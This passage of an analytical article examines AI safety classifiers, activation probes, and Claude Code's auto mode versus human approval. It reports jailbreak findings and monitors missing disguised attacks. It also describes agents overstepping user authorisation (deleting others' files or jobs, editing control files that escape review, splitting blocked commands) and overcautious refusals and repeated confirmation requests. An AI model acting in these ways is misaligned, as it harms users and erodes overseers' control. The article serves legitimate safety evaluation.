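where *α* is the weight given to the newest token. The system then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Training is also difficult because each example has a single label for the whole conversation. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous, and an ordinary training method would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening. The researchers instead weight each position by exp(*z̄*ₜ), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A position with an average of +2 counts about 400 times as much as one at −4. This barely penalizes the probe for rating the harmless opening of a dangerous conversation as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. The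 weighting therefore suits a check that stops an answer as soon as it fires.

Roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming conversations, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of everyday conversations from WildChat. The probe did better than the cascade's old first stage and nearly as well as the second. But at the same setting, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it placed a heavier burden on scientists even though the flag rates on everyday conversations were equal.

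### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe watches every conversation and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier doesn't overrule the probe. The system adds their scores,

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier),

and refuses if the total is too high. If the limit were 0 and the classifier gave a fairly reassuring −3, a probe score of +1 would lead to a total of −0.8 and the answer would continue. A probe score of +4 would bring the total to 0.85 and stop it.

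Combining two scores helps when they make different mistakes. If their random errors have equal variance and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average's error is (1 + *ρ*)/2 times that of either score alone. Averaging therefore removes only 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9, but 30% at 0.4. On the red-teaming conversations, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks, with less computing, than pairing the two separate classifiers. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to report the results, which makes every pair look slightly better than it should. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

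The formula also accounts for the final saving. A probe uses almost no compute, and in live traffic it escalated about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage. If the second stage's compute is again set to 1, the average falls from 0.433 to about 0.055. This is a factor of 7.9, close to the factor of roughly 8 that Cunningham and colleagues report.

### Four systems compared

The table below gives their results for the four systems. The computing column shows each system's extra computing as a percentage of what the oldest system's classifiers needed, and the vulnerability column shows high-risk findings per thousand red-teaming attempts.

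| System | Relative computing | Vulnerability rate | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100.0% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the cascade dominates both systems above it. The final system doesn't dominate the cascade, because it refuses more requests. The choice is therefore between the last two rows, and it depends on whether cutting the check's computing by seven-eighths is worth 140 more refusals per million requests.

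The final system adds roughly 1%, not 3.5%, to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers. This fits the earlier estimate, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage on a smaller main model. At around 1%, the cost of computing is a weak reason for any developer of large models to go without such a check, and refusals are a better reason.

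The same summary claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations over an unguarded model, for a chemical-weapons filter. The 0.05% is the share of requests that a filter with wider rules refused.

The table's 0.073% for the oldest design comes from a later version, not from the 2025 measurement. Anthropic built this version with the same two-classifier structure but the wider rules, and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its refusal rate comes from the first week of live use, according to the paper's appendix. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is 32%, a fairer estimate of the improvement than 87%. The comparison is still imperfect because, according to the main text, the final system's 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment on a different model.

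### How firm are the vulnerability rates?

The four vulnerability rates are based on a total of 21 findings. The ranges below are calculated from the counts, assuming the findings were independent.

| System | Model protected | Findings | Attempts | Rate per thousand, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
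| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four ranges overlap. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. The data are therefore almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, red-teamers would find one or none about 12% of the time.

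There is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The three newer systems that do so had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the one that doesn't. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of the newer systems less than 5% of the time.

But other things changed between rounds besides the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted the money towards attacks that answered more of the questions. It also gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made attackers more effective. If so, the newer systems are more robust than their rates suggest. However, a newer main model may have refused more by itself, which would make the newer classifiers look more effective than they are. The researchers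 think the main model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

Attempts also vary in how much effort they take. The average high-risk finding against the cascade took 33 hours, and the only one against the final system took 30. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts in that time, so a determined group might still succeed despite a low success rate per attempt. A finding may also be less useful to the attacker than it seems, because jailbreaks can make the model less accurate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two jailbreak methods lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

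According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the reward programme broke the cascade, finding universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The vulnerability rate doesn't include their successes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found universal jailbreaks against deployed Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute and its American counterpart had tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The reward programme's results support the claim that the redesign kept roughly the same protection while using far less computing, but not that the protection is complete.

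### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google separately reached a similar design. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and combined them with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe passes prompts with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Gemini.

This cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe is nearly free, that cost implies that Gemini did only about 2% of the work it would have done alone. The error was lowest when the cascade called Gemini about 8% of the time, although the error bars were wide. The weighted error counts a false alarm on a legitimate security question as two-fifths of a missed attack. An operator whose customers are security professionals would give such false alarms much more weight and might choose a different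 cascade.

Google's tests also show where simple probes fail. The long prompts in the table below averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote to disguise them.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
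| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Probe Google selected | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed nearly every long attack, because a short harmful request barely changes the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A probe that used the highest running average could detect such a request, but longer prompts gave it more chances to raise a false alarm, and it flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe Google selected uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, with weights learned in training, and largely avoids both problems.

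The second row's result may not apply to Anthropic's probe. Both probes use a running average, but Google set *α* to 0.5, so the latest three tokens carry seven-eighths of the weight. In the earlier example, the stray word that scored +10 would lift that average from −4 to +3 and set off the alarm. Smoothing about as much as a 16-token window would require an *α* near 0.12, and the same word would then lift the average only to about −2.3. Google's linear probe also read a single layer and was trained without Anthropic's special weighting. Kramár and colleagues say they didn't test probes that read every layer. Anthropic's own comparison of probes cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how they behave on very long inputs.

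The last column of the table matters most for protection. Google's selected probe missed about twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A probe can therefore replace most of an expensive model's work on ordinary prompts, but the saving may reduce protection against skilled attackers. That loss may not show up in a cascade's overall error rate if the test contains few such attacks.

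### Later work on the same design

Developers now commonly use a lightweight screen followed by a stronger judge, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two freely available constitutional classifiers, one with 0.8 billion parameters to screen every prompt and one with 4 billion that can review borderline cases. If compute is proportional to model size and the small model escalates 10% of prompts, the pair uses 20% + 10%, or 30%, of the compute needed to run the larger model on every prompt. A group without access to a model's activations can therefore still get much of the saving, though not the eightfold reduction Anthropic achieved with a probe.

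A probe may also behave differently when the main model runs on other hardware settings, since these slightly change the model's activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the settings never moved accuracy on prompts by more than 0.47 percentage points. On text the model had generated, accuracy moved by up to 2.35 points, mainly because the changed settings led the model to write different words. Operators who calibrate a probe on generated answers should therefore use their production settings.

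Anthropic has since applied the idea of reusing work to monitoring after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-assessment, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to judge whether the conversation was harmful. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the judgement needs only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

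A false positive rate of 1% is 20 times the final system's refusal rate and would be far too high for a check that blocked answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment picks out conversations for later investigation, while real-time classifiers still do the blocking. Self-assessment can therefore be accurate enough for its job even with that error rate.

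An efficient design can still be set very strictly. In June 2026, months after Anthropic had introduced the more efficient system, asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. The reduction came partly from a better classifier and partly from a looser policy that allowed more kinds of questions.

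## When does asking for approval stop protecting users?

The classifiers described so far act without consulting anyone. An agent can instead stop and ask the user, as the network administrator's agent did before installing a patch. The user knows what they wanted, while a classifier has to infer it. But asking protects only people who read the question, and someone who has just approved a hundred harmless commands may approve the next one without looking. This loss of attention is usually called approval fatigue.

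The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. In 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, and later made it the default.

### What users did with the prompts

In March 2026, users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

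A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them. The rise since March could mean that users were paying even less attention, or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. The comparison with permission prompts isn't exact, because someone may reject a safe plan just to get a different approach, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. But a plan is also easier to judge. It comes once, in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work, and the user has to figure out what a line of code will do.

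Many users found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

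A prompt before every command stops protecting users once they switch it off. They lose the warnings about dangerous commands along with the prompts about harmless ones, so a looser check that they leave on may protect them better.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets many actions run without review. These include reading and searching files, which can't change anything, and editing files inside the user's project, where programmers usually keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. A classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

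The classifier has two stages, like the cascades that reduce computation in Anthropic's other checks. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no in one token and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and artificial attempts to leak data.

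| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also let through about a ninth of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught. Without the reasoning stage, auto mode would block about one in twelve ordinary actions.

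With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases may also be easier than average because the set includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

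The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions an attacker plants in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier also can't check facts that appear only in material it doesn't receive, such as who owns a job the agent is about to cancel.

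### Why an agent can tolerate false blocks

Suppose the classifier reviews 200 legitimate actions in a session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

If every false block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. A false block therefore usually leads to only one more attempt, and the user may never notice. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take an average of 5,000 legitimate actions to accumulate 20 false blocks.

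But further attempts also give an overeager agent more chances to do harm, just as they help an attacker. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent tries three independent ways of reaching the same harmful result, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

The real chance is probably lower, because an agent that receives a good reason for a block may drop the idea.

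### A test of 1,053 people

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

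The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how much their decisions overlapped. Some of its counts are calculated from the published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so asking them to approve each one would have added very little protection.

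Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The study would rule this out only if the vendor had randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

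Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might restore some attention, but it wouldn't by itself make these testers good reviewers.

In this artificial setting, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are not always so obvious.

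Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode the default. Its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they resembled the cases Anthropic had tuned the classifier for. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this study, so readers can't weigh the 89% against the false blocks.

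These weaknesses probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would catch only about 41%.

Anthropic's stated question was whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That comparison is a large part of the case for the new default, and it is reasonable for a setting that applies to everyone who hasn't chosen another. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

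### Figures from ordinary use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

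These figures are observational, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can go seriously wrong, and will look worse than auto mode sessions even if human review is just as good.

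The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which did serious harm, and the systems flagged all six. If they flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Customers on Team and Enterprise plans who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. This finding is also observational, so the most active programmers may have adopted auto mode first, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with auto mode. That is better evidence that auto mode reduces friction, but it doesn't measure safety.

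At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. However, at a false positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce the same 10% if each session had about 26 reviewed actions. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

### A harder test of auto mode

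Independent researchers got much worse results in a deliberately difficult test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are easy to overstep. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where jobs with similar names belong to other people. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items they could cover and how important the affected system is.

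The researchers ran the requests in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and Claude Opus compared each with a fixed list of what the user had authorised. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| Task | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling computing jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
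| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches (parallel versions of code) | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list directly, and auto mode lets such edits through without review. Of 93 file edits, 51 were unauthorised, and all 51 went ahead. The assumption that users can undo an edit later is weaker when the file controls a live system.

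Excluding the file edits helps less than one might expect. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The remaining difference from Anthropic's results probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other under nearly identical names, and the classifier doesn't receive the output that would show who owns what. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, but 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorised each target, though they caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern.

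Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict the 17% miss rate, because the two tests measure different workloads. Even so, Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent acting on a vague request to clean up old branches, and an agent guessing which job to cancel when a user says "my job". In AmPermBench, more than half of the unauthorised actions in both kinds of task went ahead.

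The false positive rate was also far above Anthropic's 0.4%. Most everyday actions are plainly harmless, while AmPermBench counts only changes to ambiguous targets. The agent also sometimes split a blocked command into several and tried each one, which added to the false blocks. Auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorised actions on systems described as important, compared with 9.2% on less important ones.

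If the classifier wrongly blocks 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviews, a session will reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 63 such actions, and the user will be answering prompts again, even though the agent can try another route after a block. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no check, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier. For example, it now receives the state of the user's saved work before a command that might discard unsaved changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic added more context of this kind. According to Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks differ from the honest misunderstandings in AmPermBench, so the improvement may not carry over to those misunderstandings. Later security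 research, including *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has also found that checks that judge a command by its text can miss harm in the code the command runs.

### From programmers to everyone else

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Version 2.1.283 made it the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for the same three plans, and that enterprise administrators would get an email before it became their organisations' default.

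Anthropic's August figures cover only Claude Code. People who use other apps may find technical prompts even harder to judge, which would strengthen the case for automated review. But an agent that sends an email or changes a shared calendar can do harm that restoring a saved copy won't undo. Both the miss rate and the damage from each miss may be quite different for such actions than for code.

### Asking about fewer things

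Approval fatigue is a form of habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. People learn to click through familiar browser warnings, and doctors override most drug-safety alerts in hospital software, often because the alert doesn't matter for that patient. The common remedy is to remove alerts that are rarely useful.

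Some Claude Code customers have arrived at a similar arrangement, in which a person still makes the few decisions where they have the most to add. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each review of a colleague's work before it goes out. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

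*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes *informed abstention*, in which an agent pauses only if it lacks a required detail, can't confirm the state of a system, or doesn't have approval for a consequential step. When it pauses, the agent must say what is missing. If a manager asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent asks which one, a question the manager can't answer by clicking "approve" out of habit.

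They compared two ways of getting agents to pause with a baseline in which agents were told only to work efficiently and without delay. One was a general instruction to avoid guessing and to make sure the user wants any sensitive operation. The other was a checkpoint, a program outside the agent that examines each tool call before it runs. It looks for missing details, confirms the system's state, and has a separate model judge whether the user has approved the action.

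The test used 144 simulated requests in personnel management and server administration. The agent should have paused in 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user had already given clear approval. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Hazardous requests stopped: instruction | Hazardous requests stopped: checkpoint | Approved tasks completed: baseline | Approved tasks completed: instruction | Approved tasks completed: checkpoint |
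|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 approved tasks with the checkpoint but only one with the general instruction, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint stopped more hazardous requests than the instruction did for all seven models, but Llama completed fewer approved tasks with the checkpoint.

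The comparison is also seriously flawed because agents in the checkpoint condition, unlike those in the instruction condition, were told not to ask again once the user had confirmed an action. Since repeated asking was the main problem, this extra sentence may account for much of the improvement. A fairer test would give it to both groups. The sample of approved tasks is also very small, and probably consists of four original scenarios and paraphrases of them.

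The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether users read approval requests more carefully when asked only about consequential commands. An operator could test this by combining the study's approach with the tester study's method. The operator would randomly assign people to be asked about either every command or only the consequential ones, plant one dangerous command in each session, and compare how often each group refused it.

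Asking for approval selectively would reduce the burden on users even if they paid no more attention to each prompt. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the system asks about every command, users answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. If it asks about only ten in every 1,000, including the dangerous one, they answer about 74. But they would still approve 86% of the dangerous commands, so selective prompts would protect users better only if users also read the prompts more carefully.

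## What should happen after a check flags a request?

Suppose a check wrongly flags the network administrator's question about a known flaw in a company server. If the system refuses, the administrator gets no answer, but if it pauses for a more careful check and then continues, the full answer arrives a few seconds late. The false positive rate is the same in both cases, but the pause does much less harm.

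The system could also pass the question to a weaker model and announce the change, weaken the answer secretly, or start running extra checks on everything the administrator sends. The table compares these responses when the flag is a mistake and shows what an attacker could learn from each.

| Response | Delay | Lost quality | Predictability | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Time spent rewording | The whole answer | High if the system gives a reason | This wording set off the check |
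| Pause for a second check | The length of that check | None if it clears the request | Moderate, since similar questions may take different times | The request looked suspicious, and whether it passed |
| Visible fallback | Time to write a new answer | The gap between the two models | High if the answer carries a label | This wording set off the check |
| Hidden weakening | Little or none | Unknown to the user | Very low | Little, unless the attacker can test the answer |
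| Extra checks on an account | Some on every request | None if the checks clear each request | Low, since it depends on past requests | Recent requests looked suspicious, but not which ones |

### The cost of one false flag

The cost of a false positive, *K* in the earlier formula for choosing a setting, therefore depends on the response. Suppose again that a wrongful refusal costs $0.50 and that users' time is worth $20 an hour. If a pause lasts *t* seconds and the careful check clears a share *c* of the wrongly flagged requests, each false flag costs

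*K*(pause) = *vt* + (1 − *c*) · *K*(refusal),

where *v* is the value of a second. With a five-second pause and a careful check that clears 95% of these requests, the cost is about 5.3 cents. The quick check could then raise about nine times as many false alarms as one that refused immediately, for the same total burden. An operator can use that room to make the quick check stricter, though the careful check will also wrongly clear some attacks.

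Suppose the system sends flagged requests to a weaker model and tells the user it has done so. If the weaker model's answer is good enough four times in five, and a poor answer costs the user as much as a refusal (50 cents), a false flag costs 10 cents on average. If the system hides the switch, the user has no reason to distrust the answer. If each poor answer then wastes half an hour, worth $10, a false flag costs $2 on average, four times as much as an open refusal. These amounts are invented, but a hidden failure will usually cost more than a visible one because the user keeps working with a bad answer.

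A fallback to a weaker model also gives an attacker whatever that model can provide, so it is safe only in subjects where that model isn't dangerous.

### How GPT-5.6 pauses an answer

OpenAI pauses some answers from Sol and Terra, the two stronger models in the GPT-5.6 family, which became broadly available in July 2026. Activation classifiers, like the probes described earlier, read the model's internal values as it writes. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful text may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the answer continues or ends. OpenAI reserves these pauses for higher-risk uses. It trains the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns in the internal values differ.

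A two-stage system also scans every conversation on all three models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. First, a quick classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks. On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers run alongside it, and a flag from any classifier sends the text to the second stage. There, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules classifies any threat the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers.

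OpenAI reports the share of risky cases that the whole monitoring system caught.

| Subject | Caught in the prompt | Caught in the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test cases were deliberately hard, so recall on ordinary attacks may be higher. They included borderline requests from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. If "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, checking the prompt as well as the answer raises recall by 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity. Nearly every cybersecurity case that got past the check on the answer had also got past the check on the prompt.

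The card's safeguards section gives no false positive rate for these monitors and no figure for the delay. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's commentary on the preview, quotes OpenAI as saying before the general release that it wanted to learn "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". The July card doesn't report an answer. Without the length of a typical pause and the share of paused answers that continue, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much the pauses disrupt legitimate users' work.

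These gaps also make it hard to interpret the roughly tenfold rise in blocked cyber activity that OpenAI reports for Sol over earlier models. If the whole increase came from catching more of the same attacks, the earlier safeguards must have caught at most about a tenth of them. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that the reasoning model in the second stage performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5. Much of the increase probably comes from blocking more kinds of activity, from a rise in attacks or from more false positives.

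### Fewer refusals inside the model

The main model can also refuse a request before any monitor acts. OpenAI tested this separately with biology requests. "Dual-use" requests concern work that could serve legitimate research or a weapon.

| Model | Severe requests: safe answers | Dual-use requests: safe answers | Benign requests: not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
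| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |

GPT-5.5 scores better than GPT-5.2 in every column. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol wrongly refuses fewer benign requests (11 per 1,000 instead of 83) but answers more severe requests unsafely (57 per 1,000 instead of 42). OpenAI calls the change in safety a slight regression. The table gives no sample sizes, so the fall of 1.5 percentage points on severe requests could be partly chance.

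Whether this was a good trade depends on the monitors behind the model. If they caught 94.8% of unsafe biology answers from either model, about 3.0 unsafe answers per 1,000 severe requests would get through with Sol, compared with 2.2 with GPT-5.5. That is less than one extra per 1,000, in return for 72 fewer refusals per 1,000 benign requests, which are much more common. But a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the monitors. OpenAI trains the two separately to make such shared mistakes less likely, but doesn't report how often they happen.

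The gain for biologists is also uncertain, because the test ran without the monitors. A benign question that Sol no longer refuses could still trigger a classifier and be blocked.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is both safer than Sol on unsafe requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, but it gives no figures for either claim.

### Extra checks on a whole account

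A flag can also affect a user's later requests. When GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI said on a help page that an account that sent many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology could face temporary checks on everything it sent to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex could slow down the same person's chats in ChatGPT, once GPT-5.6 was available there. The checks had no fixed duration because new risky activity could extend them.

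Suppose a microbiologist sends 200 requests a day, ten of them about pathogens, and each check takes three seconds. Checking only those ten adds 30 seconds a day, while checking everything adds ten minutes and would delay even recipe and tax questions for no reason the microbiologist could see.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of flags that triggers these checks. Suppose the threshold were five flags in 100 requests and each flag were independent. An ordinary user with a false positive rate of 0.05% would have about a one in 400 million chance of reaching it. A microbiologist with the 10% rate from the earlier example would have a 98% chance, and an attacker whose requests set off the check 80% of the time would almost certainly reach it. Counting flags therefore separates specialists and attackers from everyone else, but is much worse at separating them from each other. Verification programmes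 try to do that by other means.

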